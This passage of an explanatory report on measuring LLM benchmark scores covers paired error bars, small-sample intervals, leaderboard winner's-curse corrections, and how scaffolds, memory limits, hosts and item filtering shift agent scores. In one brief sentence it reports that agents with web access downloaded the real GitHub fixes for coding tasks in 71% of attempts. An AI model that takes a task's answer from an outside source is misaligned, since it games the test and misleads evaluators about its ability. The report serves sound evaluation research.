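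A paired comparison uses the difference between the models on each item, which is +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the variance of these differences divided by the number of items. Here are two ways in which the same scores could come about:

| | Models mostly agree | Models often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 135 | 110 |
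| Only A right | 15 | 40 |
| Only B right | 5 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 45 | 20 |
| Gap | 5 points | 5 points |
| Paired standard error | 2.2 points | 4.2 points |
| 95% interval for the gap | 0.7 to 9.3 | −3.2 to 13.2 |

The first case gives good evidence that A is better, but the second doesn't. Readers can't distinguish the two cases using only the averages and their error bars, which is one reason to publish item-level data.

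Pairing works because the same items tend to be hard for both models, so this shared difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores. Repeats are still needed to remove the effect of randomness in the responses. Wang shows that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must be about 11 points apart for the gap to be statistically significant when neither method is used. Pairing or repeats alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

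Wang analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that, with one response per item, the paired standard error of the gap between two similar models is usually about the same as the simple standard error of one model's score. On a 198-item test with scores near 75%, a gap therefore needs to be about 6 points to be convincing. The data cover only tests whose answers are marked correct or incorrect, and the analysis doesn't adjust for clusters.

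Wang also explains why one error bar per model can't be right for every comparison. Suppose B and B′ are two versions of one model, and A is a very different model. B and B′ succeed on nearly the same items, so a small gap between them can be meaningful, while the same gap between A and B may be noise.

Evaluators can also use these quantities to decide how large a test should be. Take two models whose chances of success vary evenly across the items, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. For an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap, with a 5% rate of false alarms, Miller's formula becomes:

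items needed = 7.85 × (1/12 + 1/(3K)) / 0.03²

This comes to about 3,600 questions with one response each, 1,000 with ten responses each, and 730 with unlimited repeats. Miller's paper gives 969 for the last case because it mistakenly uses 1/9 instead of 1/12. On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the smallest gap the same evaluator could reliably detect is about 13 points with one response per question and 7 with ten.

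### When the test is small

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent values follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that many of the hardest benchmarks have too few questions for the theorem to apply. The AIME mathematics competition, for instance, has 15 problems.

If a model gets 20 out of 20, p(1 − p) is zero and so is the error bar, as if the model could never fail. With less extreme scores, the interval is too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of benchmarks for models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They found similar failures for clustered items and for paired comparisons.

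For a single score, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy reasonably compatible with the result. For a score of 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%, because a model with a true accuracy much below 84% would rarely answer all 20 correctly. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and updates on the grades, which gives almost the same range here.

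The objection matters less for larger tests. For 75% on 198 items, the Wilson interval runs from 68.5% to 80.5%, and Miller's runs from 69.0% to 81.0%. The main simulations also favoured the Bayesian method somewhat, because they drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the method assumes. But when Bowyer and colleagues changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones. Since the better intervals take almost no computation, there is little reason to use the simple formula on a test with a few dozen items.

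### The luck of the leader

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of models in a table. Nine models make 36 pairs, so even if all nine were equally good, testing every pair with a 5% false alarm rate would be expected to find about two differences that aren't real.

In *evalci*, a paper about software for these calculations, Chandrahas (2026) corrected for this when comparing nine models' MMLU scores from Meta's Llama 3 report. Of the eight gaps between models with neighbouring scores, three would have been significant if tested alone but were not after the correction. These three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points, on a test with 14,042 questions. Meta had published only average scores, so Chandrahas could not run paired tests, which might have shown that some of the three gaps were significant.

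Even without private testing, ranking entries by score biases the top score upward, just as publishing only the best of many private variants does. Among many entries of similar quality, the one in first place probably got there partly by luck. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect on SWE-bench Verified. They used a copy of the leaderboard from February 2026 with 173 entries, most of which combine a model with a scaffold. The method needs to know which of the 500 tasks each entry solved, and works like this:

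1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing the same task to come up more than once. Keep all 173 results for each task drawn, so that tasks that are hard for everyone stay hard for everyone.
2. Score all the entries on these tasks and rank them again.
3. Take the entry that now ranks first and subtract its score on the full 500 tasks from its new score. The difference shows how much luck in the draw helped it. Do the same for every other rank.
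4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences for each rank.
5. Multiply the averages by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a sample of 268 tasks is noisier than the full test.
6. Subtract the result from the published score at that rank.

The usual method of drawing 500 tasks each time works badly when entries are nearly tied. Some gaps in the published table are due to luck, and full-sized draws reproduce those gaps too consistently. A smaller draw adds enough noise to reorder the nearly tied entries.

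Two entries shared first place with 79.2%. The method estimated that both scores were inflated by 0.9 points and adjusted them to 78.3%. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry came first in 26.4%, so the order of the top three is close to arbitrary.

Xu and colleagues also grouped the entries into tiers. They gave each entry a range of ranks that covers at least 80% of its results across the draws. An entry joins a tier if at least one rank falls within both its range and the ranges of all the entries already in the tier. The top tier had 13 entries, but it grows to 29 when the ranges cover 99% of results.

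The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. This comparison is approximate because the estimate comes from a later table with different competitors. The other six increases could also be due to chance, since the inflation estimate is only an average. By Wang's rule of thumb, the gap between two entries near the top of this leaderboard has a standard error of about 1.8 points, or less if the entries are similar.

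The correction was tested by splitting each of 14 benchmarks in half many times, choosing the leader on one half and scoring it on the other. On average, the leader's score was 2.4 points too high before the correction and 0.7 points off after it. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, the average bias fell from 1.4 to 0.2 points, but the typical error of a single score fell only from 2.0 to 1.6 points. The corrected score of 78.3% is therefore less biased than the original 79.2% but hardly more precise. The estimated inflation was 1.2 points in a check that allowed for tasks from the same code repository.

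The inflation varies a lot between benchmarks. It was 3.9 points on LiveBench's instruction-following test, which has 50 tasks, and 0.1 points on WildBench, which has 988. The method can't correct for test items that leaked into training data, or for developers who report only their best results.

### What a published bar means

Error bars of the same length can represent different levels of confidence. In its main chart, Epoch AI draws one standard error on each side of a score, a range that contains the true value about 68% of the time. The plus-or-minus figure beside an Arena score is a 95% confidence interval, so an Epoch AI bar must be made about twice as long to be comparable with it.

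The difference matters to readers who check whether two bars overlap. Suppose two models have equal standard errors and independent errors, and their bars just touch. If the models were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time with Epoch AI's bars and less than 1% of the time with 95% bars.

Error bars also differ in which sources of random variation they include. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that several well-known benchmarks count only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. OpenAI uses a method of this kind in its system cards and warns that it "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". The error bars for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for agents, also include only variation between reruns. With so few tasks, the choice of tasks alone can give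 a score near 50% a standard error of several percentage points.

| Source | Published bar | Chance it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, own runs | One standard error each side | Choice of items, random responses |
| Arena | 95% interval | Which votes the site happened to collect |
| Llama 3 report | 95% interval from the simple formula | Choice of items, random responses |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 95% interval | Random responses |
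| SWE-bench | None | None |

Epoch AI reports an error bar of plus or minus 3 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over 16 runs, randomness in the model's responses could contribute at most 0.9 points, so the error bar must include uncertainty from the choice of questions.

### Outside the bar

Neither Epoch AI's bars nor Arena's show how far a score would move if the evaluator had made other choices. For a benchmark, these include:

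- the prompt template and the model settings;
- the answer extraction rule, and the treatment of failed calls;
- the judge model, if there is one;
- the scaffold, if the model acts over many steps.

Arena's intervals also don't account for changes in who votes and what they ask, or for the decision to control for style. None of these error bars can show whether the items represent the work a reader cares about.

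Messing tried to measure some of the missing error by varying the judge, the prompt and the temperature along with the items. In two applications, one about safety and one about political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected error bars would be two to three times as long.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) states that more items can overcome the error from sampling them, but not the error from the judge. Messing demonstrated this on 4,676 Arena battles, with three judge models and five prompts standing in for the human voters. The average over all 15 combinations served as the true value. An evaluator who used one judge and one prompt on 2,000 battles would get a 95% interval that contained this value only 78% of the time. With 100 battles, the interval contained it more often because it was wider. Extra battles narrow the interval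 around the result for that one judge and prompt, which may differ from the average.

Which source of error matters most depends on the test. In a sample of 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate, differences between judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, which needs no judge, the items accounted for about 80% and the prompts for 2.7%. But Messing left out a fifth MMLU prompt, which didn't ask for a letter and led to many cut-off responses. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%. The size of the correction depends on which prompts the analyst accepts as versions of the same test.

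Messing's intervals suit claims about how a model performs under judges and prompts in general, but they are too wide for claims about one named panel of judges. In Messing's simulations of that narrower case, the intervals contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models in six scaffolds. The published intervals, which cover only the variation between reruns, separate 4 of the 16 pairs of models with neighbouring ranks. Intervals that also allow for the choice of tasks and scaffold separate none of them.

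## From 2024: scaffolds, model providers and computing resources

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has at least four published scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89-task benchmark that Messing reanalysed. OpenAI reported 88.0% and Anthropic measured about 81%, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard lists 83.4% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold, and 78.2% with Terminus 2, the benchmark team's scaffold. Anthropic used a third scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, for its measurement. Scores on tests like this one depend on the software and machines used to run them as well as on the model.

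### One attempt at a coding task

Benchmarks for agents give the model a computer to work on. One attempt usually runs like this:

1. The evaluation harness starts a container, an isolated environment with the task's files and a share of a machine's memory and processors.
2. The scaffold sends the model the task, some general instructions and a list of tools. mini-SWE-agent offers a single tool that runs text commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, adds tools for searching and editing files.
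3. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The scaffold runs it in the container and adds the output to the conversation.
4. The scaffold sends the conversation back to the model, which makes its next call. Each round is one step, and a hard task can take more than a hundred.
5. The attempt ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit.
6. A test suite checks the files that the model leaves behind. On Terminal-Bench, a task passes only if every test passes.

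Each part can make a model fail a task that it could have solved.

| Part | How a solvable task can fail |
|---|---|
| Tools | The model lacks a tool it needs, or misuses an unfamiliar one |
| Output limit | A response stops before the model has finished its command |
| Context window (the most text the model can take in at once) | The conversation outgrows it, and the scaffold does not shorten the history |
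| Step limit | The steps run out while the model is still making progress |
| Container | A program briefly needs too much memory, and the system kills it |
| Time limit | A slow connection or a long computation uses up the time |
| Test suite | The tests require something that the instructions do not mention |

Some of these faults lie in the benchmark itself. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes three kinds of defect: outside software that had changed since the benchmark's release, resource limits too tight for valid solutions to finish, and instructions that did not match the tests. Correcting the tasks raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking.

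Scaffolds also differ in how their attempts fail. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on the same 50 tasks, with 15 minutes per task. The table combines the two models' results, so each scaffold has 100 attempts.

| Outcome | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 40 | 47 | 46 |
| Stopped when stuck | 35 | 31 | 4 |
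| Submitted a wrong solution | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Ran out of time | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Ran out of steps | 9 | 0 | 12 |
| Hung | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Infrastructure error | 2 | 2 | 2 |

OpenCode had no step limit in this study, so its longest attempts ended in other ways. For one of the models, MiniMax M2.5, the paper's pass rates imply five more solved tasks in total than its breakdown of failures does, so these counts are approximate.

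Vats and Golev also report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. It would be surprising if the scaffolds' behaviour alone explained this gap, because Goose's totals work out at 500 to 800 tokens per step, which is very little for a program that resends a growing conversation. Vats and Golev mention differences in how the scaffolds count tokens as a possible cause.

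### Changing the scaffold

Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold changes the SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It considers the scaffold the most influential choice in setting up such a benchmark, especially for weaker models. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, explains that the effect can be large because the scaffold controls what information the model receives, which actions it can take, and whether its errors spread or get corrected.

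Those two figures are maximums, and chance may account for part of them. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of an unchanged agent on this benchmark can differ by 6 points. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore compared the effect of changing the scaffold with that of a rerun. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold reversed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, as did a rerun. Changing the model reversed 26%. They also ran four of the models on 445 other tasks. In eight of the 12 comparisons between pairs of scaffolds, they could rule out a gap of more than 5 points.

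The clearest exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger set. The output limit is the probable cause. When a response reaches the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. Thirty-four OpenCode attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Those failures make up about 7% of the 445 tasks, close to the size of the gap, although the model might have failed some of them anyway. Liu and Han reran 73 affected tasks twice with a lower limit and twice with a higher one. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 with the higher limit, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

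With another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks, but the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. A scaffold's advantage with one model or task set is therefore poor evidence that the scaffold will help with others.

Liu and Han's models and scaffolds were different from Epoch AI's, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. Liu and Han used three mature products and checked that each worked properly in their setup. Gaps can be much larger when a scaffold is poorly connected to the benchmark. In one study they cite, a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

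Terminal-Bench 2.1's leaderboard has six models that ran both in their developer's scaffold and in Terminus 2:

| Model | Developer's scaffold | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

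Five of the six models scored higher in their developer's scaffold, though some by no more than the published margins of error of 2 to 3 points. Gemini 3 Pro scored much lower in Google's scaffold, so Gemini 3.1 Pro looks better than Gemini 3 Pro there but worse in the other scaffold.

### Scaffolds and models together

Whether the scaffold or the model affects the score more depends on which models are compared. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Across the 18 models that ran in all five scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst model in the same scaffold was 47.9 points, while the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 8.3. Among the five strongest models, the median gaps were 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between scaffolds.

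The leader therefore changes with the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each came first in two scaffolds, and GPT-6.1 Sol came first in one. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 64.7% in Hermes but 53.2% in Claude Code, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 63.0%.

The study has two possible sources of bias. Several of its authors maintain OpenClaw, one of the five scaffolds, although OpenClaw's average ranked only third. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models being tested, also judged 90 of the 100 tasks. A bias toward its own work could have affected the order of the top three models, whose averages were within 1.1 points of each other, but it would not easily explain the gaps between scaffolds for a single model.

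Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied how scaffolds and models interact using public data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers several agent benchmarks. The leaderboard typically runs a model in two scaffolds, one general-purpose and one built for the benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialised scaffold consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of questions that require research and several steps of reasoning, it helped some models and hurt others.

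Kendall's τ measures the effect on rankings as the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. On GAIA, τ was 0.17, so about 58% of pairs kept their order, compared with about 50% expected for two unrelated rankings. On SciCode, rankings were largely the same in both scaffolds, but on CORE-Bench Hard the correlation between the rankings in two scaffolds was negative.

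Gundlach and colleagues also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did, after adjusting for cost and benchmark. This result doesn't transfer easily to other leaderboards. Most of the scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark, so their effects are hard to separate from the benchmark's. Most comparisons also used the same general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, and a weaker or stronger baseline would have changed the result. Gundlach and colleagues add that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. The evidence that model rankings can change with the scaffold is stronger, because it only requires comparing the same models in two scaffolds.

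### A common scaffold or each developer's own

Evaluators can choose a scaffold to suit what they want to measure. Epoch AI says a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough for comparing models, but measuring the most that current models can do requires leading products such as Claude Code. Gundlach and colleagues advise leaderboard designers to fix the scaffold that people will use if they want to predict ordinary performance, and to try several scaffolds and keep the best result if they want to find a model's maximum ability.

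Using the same scaffold for every entry removes one difference between them, but that scaffold can still suit some models better than others. mini-SWE-agent, for example, does not shorten long conversations. In one of Liu and Han's runs with Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of its 45 attempts overflowed the context window, compared with at most one in each of the other scaffolds. The other scaffolds failed most of those tasks too, so the overflows lowered the score by fewer than 11 tasks. Training can also make a model dependent on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold scored as much as 29 points lower in another.

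Testing each model in its developer's scaffold is closer to what customers get, but a gap between two entries then reflects differences in the scaffolds as well as the models. Developers can also tune their scaffolds to a benchmark. Keeping the best result from several scaffolds biases the score upward in the same way as publishing the best of several private variants on Arena. The developer's scaffold is not always the best one for its model. In ShellBench, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 56.8% in OpenAI's Codex and 60.6% in both Pi and Hermes.

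Artificial Analysis runs every model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in mini-SWE-agent, with a limit of 500 steps, while the benchmark's own leaderboard mostly uses developers' scaffolds. Epoch AI takes the scores on its *Terminal-Bench* page from the benchmark's 2.0 leaderboard and lists only the best agent for each model version, although the page's chart shows every submitted run.

### Memory, time and network access

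The same model in the same scaffold can get different scores on different machines. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that began when the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match those on the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

Each task in the benchmark comes with a recommended amount of memory and processor power. Container software has separate settings for the amount it reserves in advance and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so even a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The official leaderboard used a host that let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

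Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit at all. The Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks stayed the same. Three of the settings show the pattern:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within the noise (p = 0.40) |
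| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Between the first two rows, errors fell by 3.7 points but the success rate hardly changed. Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between the last two rows, errors fell by only 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than 2 points of that increase would remain unexplained.

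Anthropic attributes the rest to solutions that work only with plenty of memory. One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. A tight limit therefore favours the second approach, and it can change how two models rank as well as their scores.

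Other Claude models showed an effect in the same direction, but its size varied. Anthropic has not tested other companies' models rigorously. It also repeated the experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Providing five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, probably because those tasks need fewer resources.

Anthropic advises benchmark maintainers to specify both the reserved amount and the kill limit for each task. The two should be far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes, but close enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount met both conditions. Anthropic also advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations.

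Three points is a low threshold for a benchmark of this size. Anthropic reaches it by counting a resource effect of just under 2 points on top of ordinary confidence intervals of 1 to 2 points. Intervals that narrow, like Terminal-Bench 2.0's own error bars, don't account for the choice of tasks, so a lead of more than three points on matched machines may still be due to chance.

Time limits have a similar effect. In September 2025, a submission from OpenBlock Labs appeared to qualify for first place on Terminal-Bench, but the company had changed the time limits. Terminal-Bench (2025) ruled that this prevented a fair comparison, because an agent with more time may do better. Even with the same limit, a slow connection leaves less time for the agent to work. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, perhaps because of traffic on its interface, but has not measured the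 effect. It suggests running tests at several times of day and on several days.

Internet access can change the task more drastically. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could use the web, and in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts they downloaded the real fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked access to everything except the model. For Terminal-Bench 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team kept internet access open and told agents not to look for solutions to the tasks, an instruction the team describes as surprisingly effective.

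### Reasoning effort and output limits

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before they act, but its labels do not mean the same thing for every model. ShellBench tested most models at low, medium and high effort. It tested Kimi K3.1 Pro and three others at low, high and maximum, and for another three models the only choice was whether reasoning was on or off.

The effect of the setting also depends on the scaffold. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on the 45 hardest tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. Each task is worth 2.2 points, so each increase amounts to only one or two tasks. Epoch AI warns that some scaffolds set or adjust the effort in ways that an evaluator cannot see or correct.

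More effort usually means longer responses, which makes the output limit more important. Artificial Analysis limits models without reasoning to 16,384 tokens per response, or fewer if the model requires it. It gives reasoning models the maximum that their developers allow. This avoids cutting off models that need the space, but it gives models different limits.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes exceeded its output limit or ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not enabled a setting that allows 128,000 output tokens, and they say that enabling it might have helped. Sonnet 5's score of 12.4% might therefore have been higher with the larger limit, but measuring the difference would require a rerun.

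### Interfaces and hosts

Evaluators reach most models through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. Many companies support the format of OpenAI's Chat Completions API, so an evaluator can test many models with the same code. Using this format can lower scores, however, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API.

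MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a much larger effect, with its model scoring 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one. In tau-bench, the model acts as a customer service agent and another language model plays the customer, so each attempt involves many exchanges. The scores may differ because the interfaces return different amounts of the model's earlier reasoning to it at the next step. MiniMax has an interest in promoting its own interface, but it also has reason to know which one its model was designed for.

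For open models, the evaluator must choose a hosting company too. Epoch AI tested five open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and averaged four runs for each. Scores varied between hosts for every model. It found these faults:

- Some hosts rejected requests because there were too many. This was especially common with GLM-4.6 when Epoch AI used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts.
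- Some returned empty or incomplete responses before reaching the output limit.
- Some had a lower output limit than they advertised, so they cut off responses even when Epoch AI had requested more space.
- A few responses took longer than the ten-minute time limit.
- Occasionally, a model repeated part of its response until it reached the output limit.
- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the effort setting for gpt-oss from OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

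Epoch AI excluded hosts whose output limit was too low for a model to take the test properly. For example, gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA Diamond, and several hosts allowed fewer.

Persistent errors counted as wrong answers in this comparison. If a model would answer 80% of questions correctly but 5% of its calls fail at random, its score falls to 76%. Resolving the errors would avoid that loss but would not reveal a fault such as the missing effort setting, because calls with that fault appear to succeed.

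Hosts did noticeably worse with the new GLM-4.6 than with the more established Qwen3. This is a problem for independent evaluators, who want to publish scores soon after a release. A developer's own interface can serve as a reference, but it often has weaker data protection, which matters if the benchmark's questions are private. Epoch AI advises trying to reproduce a known score before trusting a host with a new test.

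### Terminal-Bench entries in late 2026

Current Terminal-Bench tables disclose more of these choices than a model name and a percentage. Here are five of the 23 entries in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, as they stood in October 2026:

| Model | Effort | Scaffold | Score | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | Claude Code | 64.8% ± 3.1 | 8.0 billion | $4,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Max | Claude Code | 61.8% ± 2.9 | 19.4 billion | $7,300 |
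| GPT-6 Astra | Max | Codex | 58.2% ± 2.8 | 1.5 billion | $3,300 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Max | Codex | 58.2% ± 3.1 | 1.5 billion | $600 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High | mini-SWE-agent | 19.1% ± 3.4 | 17.2 billion | $1,800 |

The margins cover only variation between runs. The effort labels are the scaffolds' own settings, so "max" in Claude Code and "max" in Codex are not equal budgets, as the token counts show. Sonnet 5.5 used about 13 times as many tokens as either OpenAI model.

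Every entry has an eight-hour time limit per task. The maintainers set the memory and processor allowances using Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more than the tasks needed, then choosing a level that did not affect the scores. Frontier models now rarely or never run out of time, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or responses that exceed the output limit.

The table has no columns for the scaffold's version, the output limit or the host. The version matters because popular scaffolds can have more than two releases a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite. ShellBench's report gives exact versions, such as Claude Code 2.1.292 and Codex 0.163.0.

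In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. All three ran in mini-SWE-agent. None appears in the October table, so their higher scores do not show that mini-SWE-agent is better than Claude Code or Codex.

Other leaderboards have adopted similar columns. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of professional tasks, lists effort and scaffold separately. Its top three entries each use a different scaffold and are 2.5 points apart, which is about three of the test's 122 tasks. The effort column is blank for GPT-6 Astra.

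Evaluators can now tell from Terminal-Bench's version number which old results they can keep. A change in the first number means the tasks or the agent's environment have changed, so evaluators must run the models again. A change in the second means only the grading has changed, so they can regrade the saved work. Version 4.1, for example, uses the same 66 tasks as 4.0 with updated tests. A change in the third number affects neither the tasks and environment nor the grading. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page, Copilot Fusion currently leads with 71.2%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 65.8% each. This short list omits the effort, scaffold and margin given in the full 4.0 table.

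## From 2025: which tasks are counted

A benchmark's creators decide which items to include and may later correct or remove some. Each evaluator decides which items and attempts to count. Any of these decisions can change a model's score, even if the model stays the same.

### How items enter a benchmark

GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam each started from a larger pool of candidates, which their creators filtered in different ways.

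GPQA gave each question to two experts in its field and to three skilled people from other fields, who could search the web. GPQA Diamond keeps the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. Agreement between the experts makes a faulty reference answer less likely, and the non-experts' failures suggest that a web search isn't enough to answer these questions.

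Choosing questions by who fails them also lowers the recorded scores of the people who failed. Three people who guessed on every four-option question would average 25%. On the questions that at least two of them got wrong, their recorded average would be only 17%, because the filter removes some of their lucky guesses. If they guessed again on those questions, they would again average 25%.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the original SWE-bench. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague its description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped any task that received a single rating of 2 or 3. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. OpenAI then kept as many of the longest tasks as it could and filled the rest of the benchmark's 500 places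 at random.

GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one with the best open-source scaffold. Part of the increase came from an easier mix of tasks. The developers estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take an hour or more, compared with 9% of the new set. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible ones.

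The two scores also give a rough idea of how strict the review was. If the 500 tasks are typical of the 31.7% that passed, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of that group, or 10.5% of all the tasks. The other 5.5 points of its original 16% must have come from rejected tasks, so it solved about 8% of those. OpenAI expected to lose some usable tasks and accepted this to be more confident in the ones it kept.

For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues removed candidate questions that current models could already solve. This keeps the test hard, but one failure is weak evidence that a question is beyond a model. Suppose a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0% to 100% across the candidate questions, for an average of 50%. It tries each question once, and the creators keep only those it fails. On a second attempt at the remaining questions, its average score would rise from 0% to 33% with no improvement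 in the model.

A second model that also averages 50% on the candidate questions, but with strengths unrelated to the first model's, would still score 50% on the questions that remain. The filter therefore disadvantages the models used in it. Real models tend to find the same questions hard, so the gap between two equally good models would be smaller than 17 points.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did the opposite in *Humanity's First Exam*, selecting 544 prompts that are simple for people so that a failure by a leading model would be surprising. The top five models solved 96% to 98% of the prompts in a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across groups of four related prompts. Neither exam estimates how often a model succeeds on questions in general, because both teams chose their questions with model failures in mind.

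### How items drop out of a run

OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, a fixed set that it had checked on its own infrastructure.

A model that solves 360 of the 477 tasks scores 75.5%. If it failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full set would be 360/500, or 72.0%. If it solved them all, its score would be 383/500, or 76.6%. The reported score could therefore be up to 3.5 points too high or 1.1 points too low.

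Other evaluators have left out different numbers of tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains its choice of 484 tasks and lists the counts for several developers. The last column below shows the gap between the lowest and highest possible scores on the full set, which is the number of missing tasks divided by 500.

| Evaluation | Tasks used | Tasks missing | Width of the possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
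| OpenAI, o3 and GPT-5 | 477 | 23 | 4.6 points |
| Epoch AI | 484 | 16 | 3.2 points |
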